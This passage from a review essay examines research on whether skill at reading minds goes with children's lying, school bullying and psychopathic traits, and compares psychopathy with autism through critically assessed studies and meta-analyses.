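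Wang and colleagues got the opposite result on false beliefs with slightly older children. They followed 104 preschoolers, who were four and a half on average at the start, over the same three-wave schedule with the same game. They measured false-belief understanding with several questions, and the children's scores were more evenly spread. A child who scored one standard deviation higher on false-belief understanding lied about a quarter of a standard deviation more four months later. This held in both intervals after controlling for earlier lying, age, family background, verbal ability and self-control. The two studies may differ because of the children's ages and the quality of the test.

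Learning to lie might also improve mentalizing. In an experiment that Medical Xpress (2018) describes, Ding and another team recruited 42 preschoolers, aged about 40 months, who showed no ability to lie. The children played a game in which they hid a treat in one hand and kept it if an adult chose the wrong hand. Over four days, the researchers taught half of them how to deceive the adult. These children then did better than the others on tests of mentalizing and executive function. They may have benefited from practice at working out what the adult would think.

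Wang and colleagues doubt that this gain lasts, because the researchers gave the final tests the day after the four days of practice. In their own study, earlier lying did not predict later false-belief understanding. Zhao and colleagues even found that children who lied more at the second test improved less at predicting how someone with a mistaken belief would feel. Wang and colleagues suggest that the more honest children were more sensitive to the experimenter's feelings. If so, some children may have understood how to win but held back because they didn't want to disappoint her.

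### Lies that help someone else

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Other-Benefiting Lying Behavior in Preschool Children*, tested whether children would lie to win a prize for someone else rather than themselves. They showed 109 children aged three to five a photograph of another child who couldn't come that day, then had them play hide-and-seek on that child's behalf. On average, three-year-olds lied in 1.66 of the ten rounds, four-year-olds in 4.97 and five-year-olds in 6.70.

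After adjusting for age, Zhang and colleagues found that children who understood false beliefs told more of these lies (*r* = .27). So did children who could say how characters in short stories felt (*r* = .29). Children's own emotional responses to the stories did not improve the prediction. Kind lying in this sample was therefore associated more with knowing what others feel than with sharing the feeling. Judging from the reported statistics, only about 72 children were included in these analyses. Earlier studies had found no link between false-belief understanding and lies told to help someone.

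The children may also have lied simply because they like to win. Zhang and colleagues' four-year-olds lied in about half of the rounds when playing for an absent child. Wang and colleagues' children, who were nearly the same age, lied in 4.18 rounds out of ten the first time they played for themselves. The comparison is rough because the samples are different, but there is no sign that children lied less when someone else would get the prize. The lie also deprived the experimenter of the prize, even though it helped the absent child.

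Gao and colleagues studied a lie with a clearer social purpose in 66 Chinese children aged nine and ten. An experimenter gave each child a disappointing present, such as a garbage bag, said she had chosen it personally, and asked whether the child liked it. Later a second experimenter asked the same question. The researchers counted a child as having told a kind lie if the child had praised the present to the first experimenter but admitted to the second that they disliked it. Like the 2015 experiment, the study included only children who had told the truth at the start.

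Half the children then had four weekly lessons in which they read and discussed stories about misunderstanding, persuasion, double bluffs and jokes. The others read stories about physical events. Children could score up to two points for kind lying, one for the lie and another for backing it up with a plausible explanation. Two weeks after the lessons, the trained children scored 0.81 and the controls 0.21. Children whose mentalizing had improved more also lied more, although the improvement explained only about 6% of the variation in kind lying. At six months the groups no longer differed in either mentalizing or lying.

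| | Ding and colleagues | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 42, about three years old | 66, nine and ten years old |
| Lessons | Six | Four |
| What a lie achieves | Wins a prize for the child | Spares the feelings of the person who gave the present |
| Trained against control | About 6 against fewer than 2 lies in ten rounds | 0.81 against 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 2 |
| Later test | Still a difference after a month | No difference after six months |

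The lessons for the older children included selfish lies. In one story, a girl who wants a turn on a swing tells her friend that his mother needs him at home. In another, a secretly rich beggar claims that he can't afford food. The teacher also asked what a character could say to change someone else's mind. These children later told more kind lies because the test gave them an occasion for those. The three-year-olds told selfish lies because only selfish lies could have any effect in their game. Together, the two trials are good evidence that mentalizing can serve kind or selfish ends.

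These results are not conclusive. Gao and colleagues' results leave out 14 children who missed part of the training or the later test, which may have made the groups less comparable. The control lessons also left out the writing and vocabulary exercises that the trained children did. And a child who praises a bad present may want to protect the giver's feelings or just to avoid an awkward moment. A better test would give the same trained children chances to lie for their own benefit and for someone else's, and would measure beforehand how much they cared about other people.

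Gao and colleagues' trial extends the 2015 finding to a different age and a different kind of lie, so it isn't a direct replication. *Deceptive behaviour in autism*, a scoping review, describes a closer parallel, a study in which autistic children and adolescents who had false-belief training got better at deceiving an opponent in a game, compared with others who had no training. This fits the 2015 result, but the control group had no alternative lessons, so the extra attention the trained group received might explain some of the gain.

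### Being able to lie, lying well and choosing to lie

A child is able to lie if they understand that a false statement would mislead someone and can bring themselves to say it. Lying well means keeping the story consistent when someone asks questions. Choosing to lie means doing it when they could tell the truth. A child may be able to lie but choose not to, or may choose to lie and do it badly.

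The 2015 experiment is mainly about the ability to lie. The children had a strong reason to deceive the experimenter and hardly any reason not to, so the lessons probably worked by teaching them something they needed to understand before they could lie. We can't be sure, because a child who points to the right cup may be either unable or unwilling to lie.

Mentalizing seems to matter most for lying well. In Lee and Imuta's analysis, its link with lying was strongest for keeping up a lie and weakest for lying spontaneously. A child who has peeked at a hidden toy and denies it must then avoid naming the toy too confidently, which means keeping track of what a child who hadn't peeked would know. Sai and colleagues report that executive function was also more closely related to keeping up a lie than to telling it initially.

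*Interpretive Diversity Understanding, Parental Practices, and Contextual Factors* (Prodan, Moldovan and colleagues, 2022) looked at these steps separately in 196 children aged 9 to 11. The children played a trivia game for a prize and had a chance to peek at the answers while the experimenter was out of the room. Those who better understood that people can interpret the same thing differently were more likely to cheat and to lie about it, and were better at keeping up the lie. Children with rejecting parents were also more likely to lie. But the paper also cites a study of preschoolers in which better mindreaders cheated less, possibly because they realized they might get caught.

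Differences in mentalizing may matter less once nearly all children can lie. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this explains why an earlier study by Talwar and colleagues found no relation between mentalizing and lying, either when children were about four and a half or two years later. Wang and colleagues' results show that the link can persist at that later age, but it makes sense that motives and rules would account for more of the differences between children as the skill becomes common.

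What adults say about lying can also affect whether children lie. PsyPost's *Children are less likely to use deception after being given permission* describes three studies in which researchers told some children that they were allowed to lie. In the first study, these children lied less than the others. In the second, the difference appeared only in an exploratory analysis that adjusted for how much the children had lied during practice. For the third, the researchers planned that adjustment in advance and found the difference again. The permission probably changed how the children saw the situation, perhaps by reminding them that what they were about to do was a lie. It is unlikely to have made them worse at reading minds.

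## Are school bullies good at reading other children?

*A Meta-Analytic Review on the Social–Emotional Intelligence Correlates of the Six Bullying Roles* (Imuta, Song and colleagues, 2022) describes bullying as aggression that has a goal, usually happens repeatedly and targets a weaker victim. It can be physical (hitting, kicking), verbal (insults, name-calling) or relational (damaging someone's friendships or standing, for example by spreading rumours). If mentalizing mainly helps people exploit others, bullies should be good at it, especially those who turn the rest of the class against a classmate.

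### Oafs or manipulators

Psychologists used to assume that bullies were bad at reading other children. In 1994, Nicki Crick and Kenneth Dodge published an influential account of how children take in a social situation, interpret it and choose a response. Studies in this tradition found that aggressive children often see hostility where there is none when interpreting a situation. For example, a boy may think another child bumped into him on purpose when it was an accident, and hit back. On this view, bullies hurt others partly because they misread them and don't realize how much distress they cause.

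In 1999, Jon Sutton, Peter Smith and John Swettenham argued that the image of bullies as poor at understanding others fits a child who lashes out, but not one who organizes a gang or uses subtle, indirect methods. They gave 193 children aged seven to ten stories that tested their understanding of what the characters thought and felt, then compared the scores of children who played different roles in bullying. Ringleaders scored higher than the followers who helped or encouraged them, higher than victims, and higher than the children who defended victims. The last comparison is the hardest to reconcile with the view that understanding people leads to caring about them.

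Even so, the result doesn't show that skill at reading others turns children into bullies. Sutton and his colleagues suggested that bullying might itself build the skill, since a child who keeps finding new ways to hurt the same victim may get better at predicting how others will react.

The finding also doesn't seem to hold for very young children. Monks (2000) found that young bullies were physically strong and socially rejected, but didn't have superior theory of mind. This is consistent with the 1999 study, because a small child can get a toy by pushing someone over, and knowing who will believe a rumour becomes useful only later.

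### Is a skilled bully socially competent?

Crick and Dodge replied to Sutton and his colleagues in the same year. In their model, interpreting other people is only one step in social behaviour. A child can interpret a classmate correctly and still go wrong at a later step, by valuing dominance over friendship or by expecting aggression to pay off. They objected to calling such a child socially competent. Sutton and his colleagues answered that behaviour can be undesirable without being incompetent. A ringleader who wants status, and gains it by working out which classmate nobody will defend and tormenting that child, has achieved his goal. In *Bullies* (2000), Sutton asks whether bullying is a pathology found in a few children or a common choice that makes sense in certain social settings.

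Much of this disagreement is about the word "competent". Some bullies are competent if the word means being able to reach your own goals, but no bully is if those goals must also be acceptable to other people, however well he understands his classmates. In a later review, *Bullying and Theory of Mind*, Smith points out that many measures of social competence and emotional intelligence include aspects of social desirability, so a bully could score badly just for being unkind. Smith regards theory-of-mind skills as neutral about social desirability, which makes tests of them a fairer way to find out whether bullies misunderstand other children.

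The answer also matters for schools, because teaching bullies to work out what others think and feel might help if they misread their classmates, but would be useless or harmful if they already read them well. The Independent reported Sutton's warning that some anti-bullying strategies might train bullies to manipulate their victims more efficiently.

### What 128 studies found

The 2022 meta-analysis covers 187,454 children and adolescents aged 3 to 18 in 31 countries. Its 128 studies date from 2000 onwards, so they don't include the 1999 experiment and their results are an independent check on it.

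Up to 85% of bullying episodes involve more than two people, so researchers also study the children around the bully and the victim. Imuta and colleagues distinguished six roles. Bullies lead the attack, and followers join in or cheer them on. Victims are the targets, while bully-victims bully others and are also bullied. Defenders try to stop the bully or comfort the victim, and outsiders see the bullying but stay out of it.

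The table shows how strongly each role correlated with two kinds of empathy and two kinds of theory of mind. Cognitive theory of mind means working out what others believe and intend. An asterisk marks a correlation whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

| Role | Affective empathy | Cognitive empathy | Affective theory of mind | Cognitive theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bully | −.18* | −.14* | −.04 | −.003 |
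| Follower | −.22* | −.11* | .07 | .08 |
| Victim | −.01 | −.04* | .06 | .04 |
| Bully-victim | −.02 | −.07 | No estimate | No estimate |
| Defender | .26* | .18* | .26* | .24* |
| Outsider | −.04 | −.001 | .10 | .15 |

Children who bullied more reported less empathy, but they were no better or worse at cognitive theory of mind. A child in the top half for affective empathy has about a 44% chance of being in the top half for bullying, compared with 50% for a child in the top half for cognitive theory of mind. The confidence interval for the correlation between cognitive theory of mind and bullying runs from −.13 to .13, so a weak link in either direction is still possible.

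Imuta and colleagues conclude that bullies are, on average, neither oafs nor master manipulators. Bullying would correlate negatively with mentalizing if they were oafs and positively if they were master manipulators. The pooled data also don't reproduce the 1999 ranking, in which ringleaders scored above followers and defenders. Instead, mentalizing is associated with defending but not with bullying, and the estimates for followers are if anything slightly higher than those for bullies.

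The empathy and mentalizing columns are hard to compare because all the empathy results come from questionnaires and all the theory-of-mind results come from tasks. Imuta and colleagues therefore can't tell whether bullies differ from other children in empathy but not in mentalizing, or whether questionnaires and tasks just give different results. The same child often filled in both the empathy and bullying questionnaires, and a child willing to admit to bullying may also be willing to admit to not caring about other people's feelings. The average correlation between bullying and all the empathy and mentalizing measures was −.17 when children reported their own bullying and only −.07 when classmates identified the bullies, but this difference was no longer significant after adjusting for age and for which ability the study measured.

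The cognitive empathy column is the strangest, because cognitive empathy is supposed to be nearly the same thing as mentalizing. Imuta and colleagues suggest that the questionnaires measure how inclined children are to think about other people's feelings, while the tasks measure whether they can. That would fit with other research, in which self-rated and tested cognitive empathy are only very weakly related. If so, bullies have a normal ability to work out how a victim feels, but don't bother to or don't care, which also fits evidence of callous traits among them.

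Scores on performance tasks that measure mentalizing correlated at .25 with defending and at .01 with bullying. Even if the tasks are flawed, they can detect a link with how children behave when someone is being bullied. This makes it less likely that the null result for bullying arose because the tasks are too crude to pick up differences that matter in the playground.

Defending a bullied child probably takes both motive and skill. The defender has to notice that someone needs help, think of something that will stop the bully, and risk becoming the next target. Imuta and colleagues suggest that empathy motivates children to defend and mentalizing makes them more likely to succeed. Popularity could also explain part of the correlation between mentalizing and defending, because children who mentalize well tend to be more popular, and popular children can more safely stand up to a bully.

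Taken at face value, the averages are evidence against the view that skill at reading minds leads children to exploit others. They also fit poorly with the view that the skill leads children to care, which predicts less bullying as well as more defending of victims. They fit better with the view that children use the skill to serve whatever motives they already have. But that view implies that some children use it to bully, and an average of zero can't show whether they do.

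### Mentalizing at five and bullying at twelve

Those correlations can't show whether poor mentalizing comes before bullying. To find out, Shakoor, Jaffee and colleagues followed 2,232 British twins (*A prospective longitudinal study of children’s theory of mind and adolescent involvement in bullying*, 2012). At age five, the children did eight mentalizing tasks, from simple false-belief stories to second-order ones, with a maximum total score of 12. When the children were twelve, the researchers asked mothers and children about victimization, and mothers and teachers about bullying.

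Children who were not involved in bullying at age twelve had scored 5.06 on average at age five. Later bullies averaged 4.24 and later victims 4.22. The 304 children who became bully-victims had the lowest average, 3.64, which was 0.44 standard deviations below that of the uninvolved children. Later bullies averaged 0.25 standard deviations below the uninvolved children, so the average uninvolved child scored higher than about 60% of them.

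For victims and bully-victims, the link with poor mentalizing remained after the researchers adjusted for IQ, behaviour problems and earlier involvement in bullying, and, in a separate analysis, for family circumstances. For bullies, the link was no longer statistically significant after the family adjustment. Shakoor and colleagues attribute this to deprivation and maltreatment, which make a child more likely to bully and are also associated with poorer mentalizing. But a weak link may remain, because there were only 167 pure bullies and the estimate is imprecise. Each extra point on the tests was associated with a 7% lower relative risk of becoming a bully before the adjustment and a 4% lower risk after it, with a confidence interval that only just included no effect.

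The two sets of results agree about bullies but not about victims. For bullies, the gap of 0.25 standard deviations corresponds, given the group sizes, to a correlation of about −.09, which is well inside the range that the meta-analysis allows. The gap for victims corresponds to a correlation of about −.13, but the meta-analysis found no relation between mentalizing and victimization, and its confidence intervals exclude a value that low. One possible reason is that a child who is slow to understand beliefs at five may later catch up on the tests but keep a bad reputation among classmates.

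Neither result supports the idea that bullies are skilled manipulators, but Shakoor and colleagues acknowledge that their study wasn't a good test of it. They didn't separate ringleaders from followers or rumour-spreading from hitting. They also relied on mothers and teachers to identify bullies. A child who is good at reading adults may also be good at hiding bullying from them, so the study may have put skilled bullies in the wrong group.

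### Could the average hide skilled bullies?

An average could easily hide a group of skilled bullies. Suppose a third of bullies score half a standard deviation above other children on mentalizing tests, and the other two thirds score a quarter of a standard deviation below. Bullies' average score would then equal other children's, and their scores would be only about 6% more spread out, which few researchers would detect. To find the skilled bullies, researchers have to decide in advance which ones they expect to be skilled and test them separately.

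In the meta-analysis, sampling error explained only about 5% of the variation in the results for bullies, so the true link probably differs a good deal between settings or kinds of children. Imuta and colleagues cite work by Peeters and colleagues (2010) that describes two kinds of adolescent bully. Some are popular and socially intelligent, and bully to gain power. Others have low status and slight deficits in social intelligence, and bully in response to what they see as threats. The first kind resembles Sutton's ringleaders and the second resembles the aggressive children in Crick and Dodge's account, so both sides may have been right about different children.

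The pooled evidence on ringleaders is less clear than it appears in the table. The estimate for bullies is based on 91 studies, but the estimate for followers is based on only 21. Many studies therefore did not measure following separately, and the children they counted as bullies probably include some who only joined in.

The correlations were almost identical for physical (−.15), verbal (−.14) and relational bullying (−.14), although relational bullying might also be expected to take skill, since excluding someone requires the cooperation of other children. Imuta and colleagues were somewhat surprised, and note that children who bully in one way often bully in others too. But these figures combine empathy with mentalizing, and most of the data on bullies concern empathy. They show that relational bullies, like other bullies, report low empathy, but not whether they are better at working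 out what people think.

The developmental psychologist Patricia Hawley studies how children compete for toys, attention and influence. Some get them mainly by helping, persuading and trading favours, and others mainly by threats and force. Hawley calls children who do a lot of both "bistrategic controllers". In her research, these children are aggressive but often popular, which is hard to reconcile with the view that aggression reflects a lack of social skill. A girl who shares her lunch with one classmate and threatens to stop being friends with another may need to know what each of them wants or fears.

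This is suggestive, but Hawley classifies children by how they behave rather than by how well they mentalize. Popularity is a poor substitute for a test of mentalizing, since the two are only weakly linked. Some children who mix kindness with coercion may be excellent mindreaders, but others may just be confident, attractive or rich.

*Ringleader Bullying* (2013), a study of 100 psychiatric inpatients aged 10 to 15, tests motive more directly. It reports that the link between mindreading skill and leading the bullying depended on narcissism, an inflated sense of one's own importance. Better mindreaders were more likely to be ringleaders if they were highly narcissistic, and less likely if they were low in narcissism. This is what we would expect if children use the skill to get whatever they already want, and it shows how two real but opposite links could cancel out in an average.

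The sample is small for this kind of claim. Even if the true correlations were .20 in the more narcissistic half and −.20 in the less narcissistic half, a study would need about 200 children to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Young people in a psychiatric hospital may also differ from those who lead cliques at ordinary schools, where ringleaders have more to gain from being liked.

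## Psychopathic traits and the ability to read minds

Psychopathic traits are callousness, manipulativeness, impulsivity and antisocial conduct. They vary by degree across the population. In prisons, clinicians rate them with the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which covers interpersonal and affective traits, such as pathological lying and lack of empathy, and lifestyle and antisocial traits, such as irresponsibility and criminal behaviour. Studies of the general public mostly use questionnaires. Song and colleagues cite estimates that 1% to 4.5% of adults and 10% to 35% of prisoners are psychopaths.

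People who score high on psychopathic traits are a useful test case because their motives are clearer than a school bully's. They use others for gain and feel little remorse. If they read minds well, that would show that understanding people isn't enough to make someone care about them, but it wouldn't show that the understanding caused the callousness.

### Understanding without caring

A common view is that psychopaths know what other people think and feel but don't care. The psychologist James Blair's influential explanation is that most children find another person's distress unpleasant, so they learn not to cause it. On his account, a child who isn't bothered by distress doesn't learn this, even if he has no trouble working out what other people are thinking.

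Blair and colleagues (1996), in *Theory of Mind in the Psychopath*, gave 25 psychopaths and 25 other prisoners an advanced test of mind reading, in which they read short stories and explained why the characters said what they said. The two groups' scores did not differ significantly. The psychopaths did significantly better than the most able autistic adults who had taken the test before. *Theory of mind and psychopathy* (2003) reports a similar result on the Eyes Test for 19 psychopaths and 18 other men in forensic settings.

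These results rule out a severe difficulty, but they can't establish that psychopaths mentalize normally. With 25 people in each group, even if the average scores had been identical, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would have extended nearly 0.6 standard deviations in either direction. The study would quite often have missed a deficit of half a standard deviation. Both groups were prisoners, so the comparison doesn't show how either group compares with people who have never been in prison.

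### The pooled evidence

Song and colleagues combined 142 results from 42 studies of 7,463 people and found that those with stronger psychopathic traits did slightly worse on mentalizing tasks (*r* = −.126). The table shows how the correlation varied between kinds of people, tasks and traits.

| Results pooled | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All results | −.126 | −.168 to −.083 |
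| Adults | −.147 | −.198 to −.097 |
| Children and adolescents | −.111 | −.181 to −.041 |
| Community samples | −.170 | −.218 to −.123 |
| Prison, forensic and psychiatric samples | −.107 | −.237 to .023 |
| Tasks about thoughts, beliefs and intentions | −.146 | −.236 to −.056 |
| Tasks about feelings | −.118 | −.163 to −.071 |
| Tasks that meet both criteria for mentalizing | −.112 | −.179 to −.045 |
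| Tasks that fail at least one criterion | −.135 | −.188 to −.081 |
| Interpersonal and affective traits | −.130 | −.191 to −.069 |
| Lifestyle and antisocial traits | −.112 | −.192 to −.033 |

The deficit is about the same size for tasks that meet the stricter definition of mentalizing, so it doesn't seem to come from bad tests. Publication bias probably doesn't explain it either, since Egger's test was not significant and trim-and-fill made the correlation stronger (−.164).

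Blair's account predicts that psychopaths should have trouble with other people's feelings but not with their thoughts. Song and colleagues found no significant difference between tasks about feelings and tasks about thoughts, and the estimate for thoughts was if anything slightly worse. This also counts against the idea that psychopaths manipulate people by reading them unusually well. Song and colleagues suggest that psychopaths may instead rely on assumptions about what others think, or on shallow flattery and deception. These methods could still work, since a swindler who tells the same sad story to a hundred strangers needs only a few of them to believe it.

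The deficit is small, though. Earlier meta-analyses that Song and colleagues cite found correlations with poor mentalizing of .21 for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, .28 for depression and about .5 for schizophrenia. Part of the deficit may also have little to do with mentalizing, because people with lower general intelligence do worse on these tasks and people who aren't interested in others may not try hard on them.

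The evidence is weakest for the people the classic claim was about. The confidence interval for prison, forensic and psychiatric samples includes both zero and a deficit nearly twice the overall average. These samples did not differ significantly from community samples, so psychopathic prisoners may have the same small deficit as everyone else with these traits, a larger one, or none.

Most of the studies were too small to reliably detect a weak correlation on their own. Song and colleagues calculate that the median study had about a 22% chance of detecting a correlation of −.126. For an 80% chance, a study would need about 388 participants with a one-tailed test, which looks only for a deficit, or about 490 with the more usual two-tailed test. Only five of the 42 studies had at least 388 participants, and all five sampled the general public.

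Low statistical power helps explain why reviewers have disagreed. *A Systematic Review of Theory of Mind Abilities in Psychopathy*, a master's thesis (Ismaili, 2021), reviewed 24 studies of adults and concluded that they mostly support intact mentalizing. But if there were a real deficit and each study had a 22% chance of detecting it, nearly four in five would be expected to find nothing significant. A reviewer who counted those results as evidence of intact ability would reach the wrong conclusion, however many small studies they read.

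The two reviews also disagree about which psychopathic traits matter. Ismaili concludes that people with strong interpersonal and affective traits tend to have intact or even superior mentalizing, and that people with strong antisocial traits do worse. *Study finds some psychopaths have enhanced recognition of others' emotions* (Levesque, 2015) describes one study behind this view, which tested 92 Norwegian prisoners. Those with stronger interpersonal and affective traits tended to do better on the Eyes Test. Song and colleagues instead found a slightly larger deficit for interpersonal and affective traits than for antisocial ones.

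That difference is only .018. It was statistically significant (*p* = .037), but it was the only significant result among eight tests of possible moderators. Even if there were no real differences, eight independent tests would produce at least one such result about a third of the time. The results as a whole vary a good deal (I² = 79%), so some groups of psychopathic people may well read others better than average, but it isn't clear which groups.

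### When meaner people scored higher

Gillespie and Abu-Akel (2025), in *Psychopathic meanness is associated with fewer over-mentalizing errors*, found that callous people had an advantage on the MASC, the film-based mentalizing test. Their 92 participants (64 women) were healthy adults with an average age of about 20. A questionnaire measured three psychopathic traits: boldness (fearlessness and social dominance), meanness (callousness and lack of remorse) and disinhibition (impulsiveness and poor control of emotions).

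Gillespie and Abu-Akel found that people who scored higher for meanness made fewer mistakes, even after controlling for gender, IQ, autistic traits and the other two psychopathic traits. They had expected psychopathic traits to go with worse scores. People who scored one standard deviation higher for meanness made about 1.7 fewer errors on the 45 questions, where the average was 10.6 errors. Meaner people were less likely to read too much into what the characters did. This is plausible, since someone who pays little attention to emotional signals may also be less likely to imagine them.

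However, the meanness scores are strangely high. The average was 43.98 on a scale from 0 to 57, so a typical participant would have endorsed most of the callous statements. That would be surprising in any ordinary sample, especially one made up largely of young women, many of them students. Gillespie and Abu-Akel acknowledge that their averages are somewhat higher than in other Western community samples, but cite one sample as similar. That sample averaged 35.8 for meanness, about eight points lower than theirs, and 49.3 for boldness, compared with 26.1 in theirs.

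The meanness scores may have been reversed, so that a high number meant low meanness. If so, the average was about 13 out of 57, and meaner people actually made more errors, as the meta-analysis would lead us to expect. We can't tell from the paper whether this happened, and the sample may instead have been unusual. Until someone checks the scoring or repeats the study, the result deserves little weight.

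An earlier study with the same test found that adolescents with more callous traits over-mentalized more. Gillespie and Abu-Akel suggest that, as they grow up, people with psychopathic traits come to rely less on emotion and more on reasoning to understand others, and so make fewer errors. The meta-analysis doesn't support this explanation, because the deficit was no smaller in adults than in children and adolescents.

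### Able to read minds, but not inclined to

Mentalizing tests measure how well people can read minds, but people with psychopathic traits may differ from others more in how readily they do it. For example, a prisoner may work out what a parole board wants to hear but not notice that his cellmate is frightened.

*Psychopaths fail to automatically take the perspective of others* (Drayton, Santos and Baskin-Sommers, 2018) looked for this difference in male prisoners. The prisoners saw a picture of a human figure, or avatar, surrounded by dots, and judged how many dots either they or the avatar could see. According to Hot Air's *How psychopaths see the world* (2018), a repost of an Atlantic article, most people are slower to judge what the avatar sees when some dots are behind it, because their own view interferes. They are also slower to judge what they see themselves when the avatar sees a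 different number of dots, which suggests that they take in the avatar's view even though it is irrelevant and makes the task harder.

When the psychopathic prisoners judged their own view, the avatar's view interfered less than usual. Their own view still interfered as much as usual when they judged the avatar's. They could take the avatar's perspective accurately when the task required it, according to a Yale press release on Medical Xpress (2018). Arielle Baskin-Sommers, one of the researchers, concludes that psychopaths seem able to consider other people's thoughts, but only when it serves a specific goal.

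If the task measures what it is supposed to, this is good evidence that the ability to read minds and the propensity to do so can differ. But an avatar that faces left may just draw attention to the left, as an arrow would. A prisoner who concentrated on his own count and ignored everything else would then show less interference without differing in mentalizing. The task also bears little resemblance to real callousness, because ignoring what a cartoon figure can see hurts nobody.

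Harma Meffert and colleagues found a similar pattern for sharing feelings. They scanned the brains of 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other people while they watched clips of one hand touching another. TherapyToronto's *Brain research shows psychopathic criminals do not lack empathy* describes the touch as loving, painful, rejecting or neutral. At first, the researchers asked participants to watch the clips as they would a favourite film. The psychopathic group showed less activity in brain regions that respond when people have such experiences themselves. When the researchers told participants to feel with the people in the clips, the difference shrank considerably.

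Meffert's study concerns affective empathy more than mentalizing. It also measured brain activity, not what the offenders felt or how they would treat someone. A man who follows an instruction to empathize with a stranger's hand for a few minutes may not want to do so after the scan.

Other studies suggest that asking callous people to take another's perspective may bring their emotional response closer to normal in only some tasks. Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, scanned 121 male prisoners, 37 of them with high psychopathy scores. When the men imagined someone else in pain, those with stronger interpersonal and affective traits of psychopathy had weaker responses in the amygdala and insula, two regions involved in emotion. *Psychopathic callousness and perspective taking in pain processing*, a study of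 100 female students, reports that more callous women had weaker brain responses to pictures of injuries when they imagined the injury happening to someone else, but not when they imagined it happening to themselves.

Brain differences can also be hard to connect to mentalizing. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* discusses a study in which adolescents with conduct disorder and callous traits judged cartoons as accurately as others but had weaker amygdala responses. The researchers measured activity across the whole trial, so the weaker responses could have come from the first emotional reaction to the picture rather than from working out what the character felt.

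*Rational, emotional, or both?* concludes from this research that people with strong psychopathic traits do as well as others when a task explicitly requires taking someone's perspective, and considerably worse when it doesn't. The evidence for the second claim is limited. The first probably overstates their ability slightly, because it relies partly on small studies such as Blair's, and the meta-analysis found a small deficit on tasks that explicitly require reasoning about other minds. But a weaker inclination to think about others could itself lower scores on these tasks, if it means people get less practice or make less effort.

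If Baskin-Sommers is right, a callous person's motives affect both whether he bothers to read someone's mind and what he does with an accurate reading.

### The contrast with autism

Autistic people and people with psychopathic traits can both seem uncaring, but perhaps for opposite reasons. *Feeling, caring, knowing* (Jones, Happé and colleagues, 2010) compared the two groups in a study of 96 boys aged 9 to 16: 21 autistic boys, 21 with psychopathic tendencies (conduct problems combined with callous traits), 23 with conduct problems but without strong callous traits, and 31 comparison boys.

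To measure concern, Jones and colleagues asked the boys to imagine being aggressive towards another boy and rate how much they would care about the consequences. When the aggression was meant to get them something, boys with psychopathic tendencies said they would care less than comparison boys about making the victim feel bad, and more about being the boss. The autistic boys reported about as much concern for victims as the comparison boys. So did the boys who had conduct problems without callous traits, which suggests that antisocial behaviour doesn't by itself imply a lack of concern.

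To test mentalizing, the researchers asked the boys false-belief questions about hidden chocolate and had them describe cartoons of two moving triangles. In some cartoons, one triangle seems to be tricking the other. A description scored higher if it treated a triangle's movements as deliberate attempts to affect what the other triangle thought or felt.

| Group | False-belief questions (maximum 14) | Intentions in the triangle cartoons (maximum 20) |
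|---|---|---|
| Psychopathic tendencies | 14.00 | 12.26 |
| Conduct problems only | 13.65 | 13.16 |
| Comparison | 13.93 | 13.75 |
| Autistic | 13.20 | 11.19 |

The autistic boys did worse than the comparison boys on both tasks. Boys with psychopathic tendencies did not differ significantly from the comparison boys on either, and Jones and colleagues conclude that boys with these tendencies are good at knowing what others think. The results don't establish this. Every boy with psychopathic tendencies got full marks on the false-belief questions, but the other groups came close, so the questions were too easy to show much about differences in ability. On the triangle cartoons, the boys with psychopathic tendencies scored about 0.6 standard deviations below the comparison boys, a sizeable gap, but the groups were too small to tell whether it was real.

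The boys were also asked directly what someone thinks in the false-belief task, whereas with the cartoons they could choose whether to mention minds. Boys with psychopathic tendencies got perfect scores on the false-belief task but did less well on the cartoons, which may mean that they can mentalize but are less inclined to. This is only weak evidence, since the cartoons were also harder and these boys had an average IQ of 87, compared with 100 for the comparison group.

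The autistic boys' concern for others matters more to the question of whether mindreading produces kindness. They scored lower on mentalizing but showed no less concern for victims. The scenarios told them outright how the other person felt, so they didn't have to work it out. In everyday life, an autistic boy might fail to comfort a friend because he hasn't realized that the friend is upset, while a boy with psychopathic tendencies might realize it and not be moved.

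The same contrast has some support among adults with milder traits. *Dissecting empathy* studied 110 adults from the general population. According to *The relationship between psychopathy and autism*, a systematic review, those with more psychopathic traits tended to share others' emotions less but did not tend to be worse at perspective-taking. Those with more autistic traits tended to be worse at perspective-taking but did not tend to share others' emotions less.

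The contrast is less clear across the literature as a whole. *Differential roles of alexithymia components in linking autistic traits to personal distress* notes that studies consistently find autistic people have difficulty working out mental states, but disagree about whether they have less emotional empathy than usual, the same amount or more. One reason is that researchers often combine compassion with personal distress. Some people have both autism and psychopathic traits, and Jones and colleagues cite a study in which children with both had difficulty understanding others and feeling for them.

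Psychologists draw opposite practical lessons from this work. Jones and colleagues warn that teaching boys with psychopathic tendencies to recognize emotions might only make them better at manipulating their victims. Song and colleagues suggest that researchers explore mentalization-based treatment, which teaches people to identify and understand their own and others' mental states. They cite a randomized trial with promising effects on anger, hostility and violence in people with antisocial personality disorder. But the treatment also covers empathy and awareness of one's own emotions, so the trial can't show that better mindreading caused these effects. The trial also didn't select people for strong psychopathic traits, the group Jones and colleagues worry about.

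### How weakly empathy predicts aggression

If callous people hurt others because they lack empathy, less empathic people should be more aggressive. They are, but only slightly. *The (non)relation between empathy and aggression* (Vachon et al., 2014) pooled 106 results from adults, including students and criminals, and found a correlation of −.11 between empathy and aggression. Someone in the top half for empathy has about a 46% chance of being in the top half for aggression. The correlation was −.20 for verbal aggression, −.12 for physical aggression and −.09 for sexual aggression.

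The weak link between low empathy and aggression may partly reflect poor measurement, because most of the research relied on a few self-report questionnaires. But most people also have reasons other than empathy for not attacking anyone, such as fear of punishment or having nothing to gain, and in many situations those reasons are enough even when empathy is low.

Research on offenders is harder to reconcile with the idea that psychopaths understand others but don't care about them. *The relation between empathy and offending* (2014) pooled 38 studies of 6,631 people and found that offenders scored lower than non-offenders on both kinds of empathy, with a larger gap in cognitive empathy (*d* = 0.43) than in affective empathy (*d* = 0.19). The average non-offender would score higher than about 67% of offenders on cognitive empathy and about 58% on affective empathy. But most offenders aren't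 psychopaths, and prisoners may differ from other people in education and intelligence, which could affect cognitive empathy more than affective empathy.

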